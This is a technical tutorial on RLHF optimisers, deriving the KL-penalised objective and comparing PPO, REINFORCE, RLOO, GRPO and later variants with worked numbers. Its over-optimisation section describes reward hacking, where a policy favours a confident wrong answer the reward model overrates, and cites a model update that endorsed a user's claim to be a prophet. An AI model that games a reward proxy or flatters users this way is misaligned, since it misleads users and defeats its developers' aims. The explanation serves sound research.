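# Choosing a policy optimiser in RLHF, and how reward over-optimisation arises

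## What does an optimiser do in reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements and gives any answer a numerical score. An algorithm then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to summarising text. Ouyang's team at OpenAI used it to train GPT-3 on a broad range of written instructions. Their labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original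 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Developers now also train models on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as running tests on code, replaces the learned score. No such check exists for most of what people ask a chatbot to do, so RLHF relies on the learned score as a substitute. In the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats the imperfection of that substitute as a permanent feature of the method.

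In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. The optimiser is the algorithm that uses scores or comparisons of responses to change the policy. Engineers also use "optimiser" in a different sense, for numerical routines such as Adam that use the resulting gradients to update the model's weights.

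### From demonstrations to a reward model

Training usually runs in three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and the model learns to make those responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The resulting model is the starting policy for the later stages.

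Good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely reduce to one correct response, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. In the second stage, therefore, the SFT model produces several responses to each prompt, labellers compare them, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

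The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number, r(x, y). To connect these numbers with human choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the formula by assuming that each response has a fixed value to the judge, that random noise from a Gumbel distribution is added to each value at the moment of judgement,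 and that the judge picks the response with the larger sum.

Training then consists of making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which labellers preferred y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser), the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over all pairs. If the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it has the two the wrong way round by one point, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient pushes the scores apart in the right direction.

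The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The formula also assumes that all labellers share one underlying scale of quality, which is only approximately true. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups and trained reward models on four, the models predicted the choices of those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the remaining group with 69.6%. Even a well-trained reward model is therefore an estimate, because it is fitted to judgements that often conflict.

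### The objective and its exact solution

In the third stage the policy answers fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores the answers, and the optimiser updates the policy. Simply maximising the score would be reckless, because the reward model has learned only from responses of the kind the SFT model writes. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from that model:

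J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over prompts x from the training set and responses y drawn from the policy π. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen model, usually a copy of the starting policy. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A divergence of 2 nats means that a typical response from the trained policy is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under that policy as under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the objective for each nat of divergence.

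*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Some researchers set a fixed limit on the divergence instead of penalising it, and some drop the penalty altogether. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set β to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and Lambert notes that many developers who train reasoning models on verifiable rewards do the same.

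For β above zero, the best possible policy has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

−β log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantity π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is the reference probability reweighted by the reward. Over all responses these weights add up to some number Z, usually not 1, and dividing by Z makes them into a proper probability distribution:

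π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The policy π does not appear in the first term. The second term is zero when π equals π_opt and negative otherwise, so π_opt is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity and interprets maximising the penalised reward as minimising the divergence from π_opt. The optimiser moves the policy towards a fixed target determined by the reward model, the reference policy and β.

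For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the formula gives weights of 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, or about 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Their sum is Z = 2.15, and dividing each weight by Z gives the second row of the table. With β = 0.25, the exponents are four times as large, so C's weight grows to about 298 and C gets almost all the probability.

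| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exact solution, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Exact solution, β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

At β = 1, a policy that always answered C would receive a reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference policy would be log 10 = 2.30 nats, so its objective would be −0.30. The exact solution reaches 0.77, and the reference policy itself 0.50. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that as β approaches zero, the solution concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce.

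A weak starting model makes the optimiser's search harder and also changes which policy is optimal. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward, and a rare response needs a higher reward to become as likely as a common one. If good answers are a thousand times rarer than mediocre ones under the reference policy, their reward must be higher by β log 1000, or about 6.9β, for the optimal policy to make both equally likely.

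### Why a known solution still needs an optimiser

With three possible responses, Z is easy to compute by hand, but a real policy can produce any sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 responses of exactly 100 tokens. Computing Z exactly would require a reward score for each of these, and for every response of any other length. Sampling gives an estimate of Z, but Rafailov and colleagues say that even the estimate takes a lot of computation. Knowing Z would still not be enough to generate text from π_opt. A language model generates one token at a time, and choosing the next token according to π_opt requires, for each candidate, the average of exp(r/β) over every way the text might continue.

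The optimiser uses a limited number of sampled responses to estimate which change to the network's weights will bring the policy closer to π_opt. It cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the weights, because choosing a token is a discrete step that gradients cannot pass through. Optimisers get around this in two main ways.

Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO, sample responses from the current policy, score them, and raise or lower each response's probability depending on how its score compares with a reference level. Direct preference methods, of which DPO is the best known, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. DPO can do this because the normalising constant Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards.

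The families also usually differ in their data. Training is online when the responses come from the current policy, and offline when they come from a fixed set collected earlier. Policy-gradient methods normally train online. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for offline data, which avoids generating text during training but means the policy learns from responses it might no longer write.

PPO with the KL penalty and DPO both approximate the same π_opt if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the network is flexible enough to represent π_opt. In practice, neither condition holds exactly and training stops before it converges, so the final policy also depends on how the optimiser updates it.

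### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

The reward r, which we have so far treated as accurate, is only the reward model's estimate of what developers care about, the quality of the responses. Researchers who study the gap call the score being optimised the proxy reward, and the score that stands in for true quality the gold reward. Ideally the gold reward would come from people, but collecting enough human labels to track it through a whole training run is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised the policy against a small model while measuring the gold reward with the large one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6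 to 4 billion parameters. This design makes the gap measurable, but it assumes that a reward model's errors in predicting another model's labels resemble its errors in predicting human labels.

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward stalls or falls. In the three-response example, suppose C is a long, confident and wrong answer that the reward model overrates, so that the gold rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0. The expected gold reward is 0.30 under the reference policy, 0.38 under the solution for β = 1, and 0.05 under the solution for β = 0.25, while the expected proxy reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06 to 1.94. A little optimisation raised the gold reward by moving probability away from A, but further optimisation reduced it to well below its starting value. Both solutions are exact, so a better optimiser would have reached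 the same loss sooner rather than prevented it.

Reward over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may earn high proxy rewards even on new prompts, but the reward diverges from what users want. Lambert's examples include wordy answers that score well without helping anyone, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the model endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Preference data that give too much weight to supportiveness can reinforce such behaviour.

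Anyone training a model with RLHF must choose an optimiser and decide how much to optimise the policy. The choice of optimiser depends on memory, the noise in each method's estimates, and how good the starting policy is. The right amount of optimisation depends on how far the policy can move from the responses that the labellers compared before the reward model's scores stop being a guide to quality. Aouad and colleagues quantify this second decision by asking how large a KL divergence a given number of human comparisons can support.

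## How do PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO compute an update?

PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO all find the direction in weight space that makes a sampled response more probable, and multiply it by a number that reflects how good the response was. They differ in how they compute that number and in how far one batch of responses can move the policy.

### The policy gradient

Write θ for the policy's weights and R(y) for the penalised reward of a response y, which is the reward model's score minus β log[π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)]. For a single prompt, the objective is

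J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) · R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Holding R fixed for the moment, the gradient is

∇J = Σ ∇π_θ(y) · R(y)

Sampling cannot estimate this sum as it stands, because ∇π_θ(y) is not a probability distribution: some of its values are negative, and together they add up to zero. The log-derivative trick turns it into something that sampling can estimate. By the chain rule, ∇ log π_θ(y) = ∇π_θ(y) / π_θ(y), so ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y). Substituting this gives

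∇J = Σ π_θ(y) · R(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y) = E[R(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y)]

The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so the mean over a batch of samples estimates it. The reward only multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, so the calculation never has to differentiate the reward model or the discrete choice of a token. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which standard software differentiates automatically.

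Raw rewards make this estimate very noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because

E[b · ∇ log π_θ(y)] = b · Σ π_θ(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y) = b · Σ ∇π_θ(y) = b · ∇(Σ π_θ(y)) = b · ∇1 = 0

Probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof requires that b does not depend on the sampled response, and that the samples come from the same policy whose log-probability appears in the formula. The same identity justifies holding R fixed above. The KL penalty inside R depends on θ, but differentiating it adds only −β · E[∇ log π_θ(y)], which is zero.

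A policy with one weight, θ, and two possible responses, A and B, shows how much noise a baseline can remove. If π(A) = σ(θ) and θ = 0, each response has probability 0.5, and ∇ log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, a single sample gives an estimate of 0.5 or 0, and the average is the true gradient, 0.25. Adding 10 to both rewards makes no difference to the Bradley-Terry model, but a single sample now gives 5.5 or −5. The average is still 0.25, but each estimate is off by 5.25. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 gives an estimate of 0.25 whichever response the policy samples. With a realistic number of possible responses, a baseline removes only part of the noise, but some baseline is nearly indispensable when the reward scale has an arbitrary zero.

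The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage. Suppose the policy answers one prompt four times, and the responses score 4, 2, 1 and 1 after any KL penalty. Each method turns these scores into a different set of multipliers.

### REINFORCE with a moving average

REINFORCE dates from 1992 and is the simplest of the four methods. Its name abbreviates the update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In current notation, the rule is

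θ ← θ + α · (R(y) − b) · ∇ log π_θ(y)

where the nonnegative factor α is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, adapted the method to RLHF by treating a whole response as one action. They reason that the reward model scores only complete responses and that each new token simply extends the text, with no random environment in between. Generating a response therefore amounts to a single choice, and every token in it receives the same advantage. Their baseline is the average of all rewards seen so far in training. One update takes five steps:

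1. Sample one response to each prompt in the batch.
2. Score the response and subtract the KL penalty.
3. Subtract the running average of past rewards.
4. Multiply the result by the gradient of the response's log-probability, and average over the batch.
5. Change the weights in that direction, and add the new rewards to the running average.

A running average takes almost no computation, but it mixes rewards from easy and hard prompts. If it were 3 at the example prompt, the four responses would have advantages of 1, −1, −2 and −2. The update would make the second response less likely, even though it is exactly average for this prompt, because the prompt is harder than most. Such errors cancel over many samples, as proved, but add noise until they do.

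### RLOO and RAFT

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) replaces the running average with a baseline specific to the prompt. The policy generates k responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the other k − 1:

A_i = R_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

The response that scored 4 has an advantage of 2.67, because the other three average 1.33. The response that scored 2 has an advantage of 0, because the others also average 2. Each response that scored 1 has an advantage of −1.33, because the others average 2.33. The update multiplies each response's advantage by its gradient and averages the four results. A hard prompt lowers both the scores and the baseline, so its difficulty doesn't distort the advantages.

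Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, as the proof requires. Including it, so that the baseline is the average of all k rewards, multiplies each RLOO advantage by (k − 1)/k. With four samples, the advantages become 2, 0, −1 and −1, three quarters of the RLOO values. The expected gradient then has the right direction but is too small, which a higher learning rate would correct.

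Ahmadian and colleagues explain that RLOO reduces noise by using each reward in the baseline for the others and by averaging k gradient estimates per prompt. However, the policy has to generate k responses to every prompt.

Reward rAnked FineTuning (RAFT) ranks the same k responses by reward, keeps the best and applies ordinary supervised fine-tuning to it. In the example, RAFT trains on the first response alone. The other three lose probability only indirectly, because raising one response's probability must lower that of others. RAFT would make the same update if the scores were 4, 3.9, 1 and 1, or if all four responses were bad and the first was the least bad. The update depends only on which response ranks first, so a reward model error matters only when it changes the top-ranked response.

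RAFT's update has the same form as a policy-gradient update, with multipliers of 1, 0, 0 and 0, but it does not estimate the policy gradient of J. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO as sums of token log-probability gradients, each multiplied by a coefficient. The methods differ in where the text comes from, where the reward comes from, and what the coefficient is. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1.

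### PPO: a critic and an advantage for every token

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a critic and a clipped objective to REINFORCE. The critic, a second network, supplies a separate advantage for each token, and the clipped objective allows several gradient steps on the same batch of responses. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO at OpenAI for simulated robots and Atari games, in which an agent takes many actions and receives rewards along the way.

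PPO fits text into that framework by treating each token as an action. The state s_t consists of the prompt and the tokens before position t. Each token's reward includes its share of the KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. The critic V(s_t) predicts the total reward from state s_t onward. Developers usually initialise it as a copy of the reward model or the SFT model, and train it to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the returns that follow.

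With a critic, one can judge a token by how much the prediction changed when the token appeared:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward at position t, and V is zero after the last token. (The general formula discounts later rewards by a factor γ. RLHF nearly always sets γ to 1, since the reward model judges the response as a whole and there is no reason to favour early tokens.) Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines the changes from position t onwards:

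A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the immediate change. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward received from position t onwards minus V(s_t).

Suppose the response that scored 4 is three tokens long and there is no KL penalty. Before the first token, the critic predicts 2, which happens to be the average score for this prompt. Its prediction falls to 1.5 after the first token and rises to 3 after the second.

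| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 1.83 | 2.45 | 1.00 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

At λ = 0, PPO would make the first token less likely even though it began the best of the four responses. This is correct if the token really was a poor start from which the later tokens recovered, but the critic may have misjudged it. At λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline. Its prediction at position t depends only on earlier text, so by the proof above even a bad critic does not bias the gradient. However, the gradient is noisier because each token's advantage includes the randomness of everything that came after it. Lowering λ reduces this variance but lets the critic's errors bias the gradient. In *Lecture 3* of the course that accompanies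 the book, Lambert gives 0.95 as the typical default for language models.

The argument for using a critic is that it can assign credit within a response, which REINFORCE and RLOO do not attempt. But *DeepSeekMath* notes that when the score arrives only at the last token, it is hard to learn accurate values for all the earlier ones. If the critic's initial estimates are poor, the first advantages are noisy. According to Lambert in *Lecture 4*, some developers therefore train the critic alone for a while before using it to update the policy.

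### PPO: the probability ratio and clipping

Generating text is slow, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the responses no longer come from the current policy. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

where π_old is the policy that generated the batch. The idea comes from importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by giving each sample a weight. If the current policy makes a token twice as likely as the old one did, that token counts double. The correction becomes unreliable when the two policies are far apart, and maximising ρ_t · A_t without any restraint would drive them apart. Schulman and colleagues therefore maximise

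min[ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t]

averaged over tokens, where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

The second token in the table has an advantage of 2.45. If its ratio has risen to 1.3, the unclipped term is 3.19 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2.45 = 2.94. The minimum is 2.94, which stays constant under small changes in the ratio, so the token contributes no gradient. If updates for other tokens have lowered the ratio to 0.7, the minimum is the unclipped term, and the gradient pushes the token's probability back up. With a negative advantage, the token would contribute no gradient at 0.7, and at 1.3 the gradient would push its probability back down.

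| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | raises the token's probability | raises it | no gradient |
| Negative | no gradient | lowers it | lowers it |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction. It is not a hard limit on how far the probability can move, because all tokens share the same weights and gradients from other tokens can still push it further.

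One PPO update consists of the following steps:

1. Sample a response to each prompt, and store each token's probability and the critic's predictions.
2. Score the responses, and subtract the KL penalty token by token.
3. Compute an advantage for every token with GAE.
4. Take several gradient steps on the clipped objective, and train the critic on the same batch.
5. Discard the batch, and let the updated policy generate the next one.

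In the original PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 raised the average score to 0.82, from −0.39 without clipping or any penalty. The average without them was negative because training left the policy much worse than random on one task. A language model that has been through pre-training and SFT starts from a far better position, so it is doubtful that it needs the same protection.

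Clipping also has no effect if each batch is used for only one gradient step. The current and old policies are then identical, every ratio equals 1, and PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient with a critic. According to Lambert's book, Tülu 3, an open post-training project, took four passes over each batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. *DeepSeekMath* used a single update per batch. Even a single pass can trigger clipping if the software splits the batch into smaller pieces and updates the weights after each one.

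### Two limits on movement: clipping and the KL penalty

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but they compare it with different policies. Clipping compares the current policy with π_old, which generated the current batch and is replaced at every new batch. The KL penalty compares the current policy with π_ref, which normally stays frozen throughout training.

Clipping alone would permit almost unlimited drift. Suppose a token's probability rises by 20% in each batch, the most that clipping encourages at ε = 0.2. After ten batches, the token is 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2 times as probable. The KL penalty applies to this accumulated change, and equals β times log 6.2 ≈ 1.8 nats whenever the policy produces that token. However, it does little to stop a single oversized step on a noisy batch. Over-optimisation depends on the accumulated distance, because the policy can leave the region where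 the reward model is accurate in many small steps as easily as in a few large ones.

The term "KL penalty" can be confusing, because Schulman and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty on distance from π_old. After each update, their algorithm doubles the penalty coefficient if the step was more than 1.5 times the target size, and halves it if the step was less than the target divided by 1.5. This "adaptive KL penalty" limits the size of a step, as clipping does. The reference policy is also not always frozen throughout training. In an iterative version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* retrained the reward model on fresh samples each round and replaced the reference policy with the current policy at the start of the round, so the penalty limited drift only within that round.

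### GRPO: the group as baseline

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but drops the critic. For each prompt, the old policy generates a group of G responses, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

The four example scores have a mean of 2, so their deviations from it are 2, 0, −1 and −1. The squared deviations average 1.5, which makes the standard deviation 1.22 and the advantages 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. (Code that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71.) Every token in a response receives the same advantage, as in RLOO, but has its own probability ratio. The objective is

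(1/G) · Σ_i (1/|y_i|) · Σ_t min[ρ_{i,t} · A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i]

minus the KL penalty, which GRPO adds to the loss and leaves out of the rewards. Here |y_i| is the length of response i in tokens. One update therefore samples a group for each prompt, scores the responses, standardises the scores within each group, and takes one or more gradient steps on this objective.

The table shows the four scores and the number by which each method multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability, before any clipping or division by length.

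| Score | RAFT | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.67 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.33 | −0.82 |

For this prompt, the RLOO and GRPO advantages differ only in scale, but the scale factor varies between prompts. If another prompt's responses scored 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the RLOO advantages would be ten times smaller, while the GRPO advantages would stay at 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt a similar weight in the update, however small the differences between its responses, which matters when those differences are mostly reward model errors. It also makes GRPO's estimate of the gradient of J biased. When all the responses to a prompt receive the same reward, neither method learns anything from that prompt.

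GRPO removes the critic but still needs a source of rewards. Zeng and colleagues' protocol for GRPO takes the reward model's parameters as an input, although they elsewhere describe GRPO as not requiring an estimated reward model. *DeepSeekMath* trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 144,000 mathematics questions, using a learned reward model, 64 responses per question and β = 0.04. GRPO became closely associated with verifiable rewards only later.

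The paper also reports experiments with a version that assigns credit to individual steps. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, the algorithm standardises these scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores of the steps that end at or after it. This recovers some of the finer credit assignment that the critic provided, but requires a reward model that can judge unfinished reasoning.

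### Dr. GRPO, GSPO and CISPO

Three modifications of GRPO appeared in 2025, largely from work on reasoning models, where most rewards are verifiable. They also apply to learned rewards, because each changes only how the algorithm uses the rewards.

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", addresses biases that come from GRPO's two divisions. It drops the division by the standard deviation, so the example advantages become 2, 0, −1 and −1, which is RLOO up to a constant factor. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is smallest when nearly all the responses to a prompt are right or nearly all are wrong, so GRPO gives such prompts extra weight. Lambert's book notes a drawback of removing this weight, which is that a hard problem with one correct answer in the group may be the most instructive in the batch. Dr. GRPO also divides by a fixed maximum length instead of each response's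 own length, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its response. Under GRPO, a bad response with an advantage of −0.82 is penalised by 0.082 per token if it is 10 tokens long but only 0.0082 per token if it is 100 tokens long, so the policy can reduce the per-token penalty for a bad answer by making it longer. Similarly, a good answer gets more credit per token if it is short.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) addresses the instability of ratios computed token by token. In a long response, one token with an extreme ratio can dominate the update, or clipping can remove scattered tokens from the update and leave the rest. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their parameters. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and clips that. If three tokens have ratios of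 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9, their product is 1.35 and its cube root is 1.11, which is used for all three tokens. The ratio then applies to the whole response, as the reward does. Because averaging over hundreds of tokens keeps the ratio very close to 1, the clipping range has to be much narrower than PPO's. Lambert's book lists default limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004 for GSPO, compared with 0.8 and 1.2 for PPO. A response contributes nothing to the update if its ratio is above the upper limit and its advantage is positive, or below the lower limit and its advantage is negative.

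Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), from the Chinese company MiniMax, addresses the loss of gradient from clipped tokens. A rare token can cross the limit after a tiny absolute change. If its probability rises from 0.010 to 0.013, its ratio is 1.3, and PPO and GRPO stop learning from it for the rest of the batch, even if it begins a crucial step of reasoning. CISPO clips the ratio but uses it only as a fixed weight on the ordinary policy gradient:

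clip(ρ_{i,t}) · A_i · ∇ log π_θ(y_{i,t})

With an upper limit of 1.2, the rare token would still contribute to the update, with a weight of 1.2. Every token therefore contributes, but none can have a weight above the limit. Capping the weights introduces some bias. The gradient also no longer falls to zero once a token's probability has changed enough, so CISPO relies more on small learning rates and few steps per batch to keep the policy close to the one that generated the data.

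Ratios are now also used to correct a mismatch between generation and training. Large training systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The samples therefore do not quite come from the policy in the formula, and the proof that baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged no longer holds exactly. A common remedy weights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at a value such as 2. Lambert's book also describes score centring, which Marek and Ryabinin proposed in 2026. This method averages ∇ log π_θ over the tokens that the generating software might have produced and subtracts that average from the sampled token's gradient. The average would be zero if the two pieces of software assigned the same probabilities.

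### Memory and samples

PPO holds four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference policy and the reward model. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO need three, since they have no critic. RAFT needs the same three if it ranks responses by penalised reward, and two if it ranks them by the reward model's score alone. Dropping the KL penalty removes the need for a reference policy in any of these methods, and using a verifiable reward removes the need for a reward model.

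| Method | Source of the baseline | Models in memory | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | average of past rewards | 3 | 1 |
| RLOO | the other responses | 3 | at least 2 |
| RAFT | none (keeps the best response) | 2 or 3 | at least 2 |
| PPO | critic | 4 | 1 |
| GRPO | mean of the group | 3 | at least 2, often many more |

For a policy with 7 billion parameters stored at 16-bit precision, Lambert estimates that each model takes about 14 gigabytes, so PPO's four models take about 56 and the three-model methods take about 42. The actual gap is wider because PPO also trains the critic, which requires memory for gradients and for Adam's two running averages per weight. At 32-bit precision, those averages alone take another 56 gigabytes for a critic of this size. Some implementations avoid most of this extra memory by giving the policy network a second output that serves as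 the critic.

RLOO and GRPO save the memory a critic would use, but they need several responses to each prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues ran RLOO with two and four responses per prompt, whereas *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for GRPO. A batch of 1,024 responses covers 1,024 prompts with REINFORCE or PPO, 256 with RLOO at four responses each, and 16 with GRPO at 64. More responses per prompt give a better baseline, but the policy learns from fewer prompts for the same amount of generation. PPO can spread its samples over many prompts because its critic applies what it has learned from earlier prompts to new ones, provided that its predictions are accurate enough to justify the memory it uses.

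## Does a strong starting policy make PPO unnecessary?

PPO's critic takes up memory, and its clipping adds settings to tune. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF needs neither, because both solve problems that a fine-tuned language model does not have. Their 2024 experiments largely support this for short answers scored by a reward model. Later work on long reasoning and multi-step tasks, which uses verifiable rewards, shows where a critic or a limit on how far the policy moves still helps.

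### The argument from a strong start

PPO was developed for settings where the policy usually starts random. A random agent seldom earns a reward, so a batch of its attempts gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. A large step on a noisy estimate can wreck the policy, which then generates worse training data for the next update. PPO's critic reduces the noise, though its errors bias the gradient. Clipping limits the damage one bad batch can do.

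A fine-tuned language model starts reinforcement learning with most of its probability on a few tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama-7B with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gave, after the first token of a response, about 60% of the probability at each step to a single token and more than 90% to the top 16. With so few plausible continuations, they argue, gradient estimates should vary little and destructive updates should be rare, so it isn't worth adding bias to reduce variance. Earlier researchers had reported that REINFORCE fails on text tasks such as machine translation, but according to Ahmadian and colleagues, those researchers had started from random or weak models.

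However, concentrated token probabilities do not guarantee low variance. If the top token had a probability of 60% at every step, the chance that a 60-token response used only top tokens would be 0.6^60, or about 5 in 100 trillion. The policy almost never writes the same answer twice, and the variance depends on how much the rewards of those answers vary. A strong start probably helps more by making most answers sensible, so that the rewards separate better answers from worse ones and give the gradient a clear direction.

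### Removing PPO's parts

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the argument by weakening or removing one part of PPO at a time. They began with λ, the GAE parameter that sets how much the advantages rely on the critic's intermediate predictions, and trained Llama-7B on dialogue data with values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward rose with each increase and was highest at λ = 1, which has the most variance but no bias from the critic.

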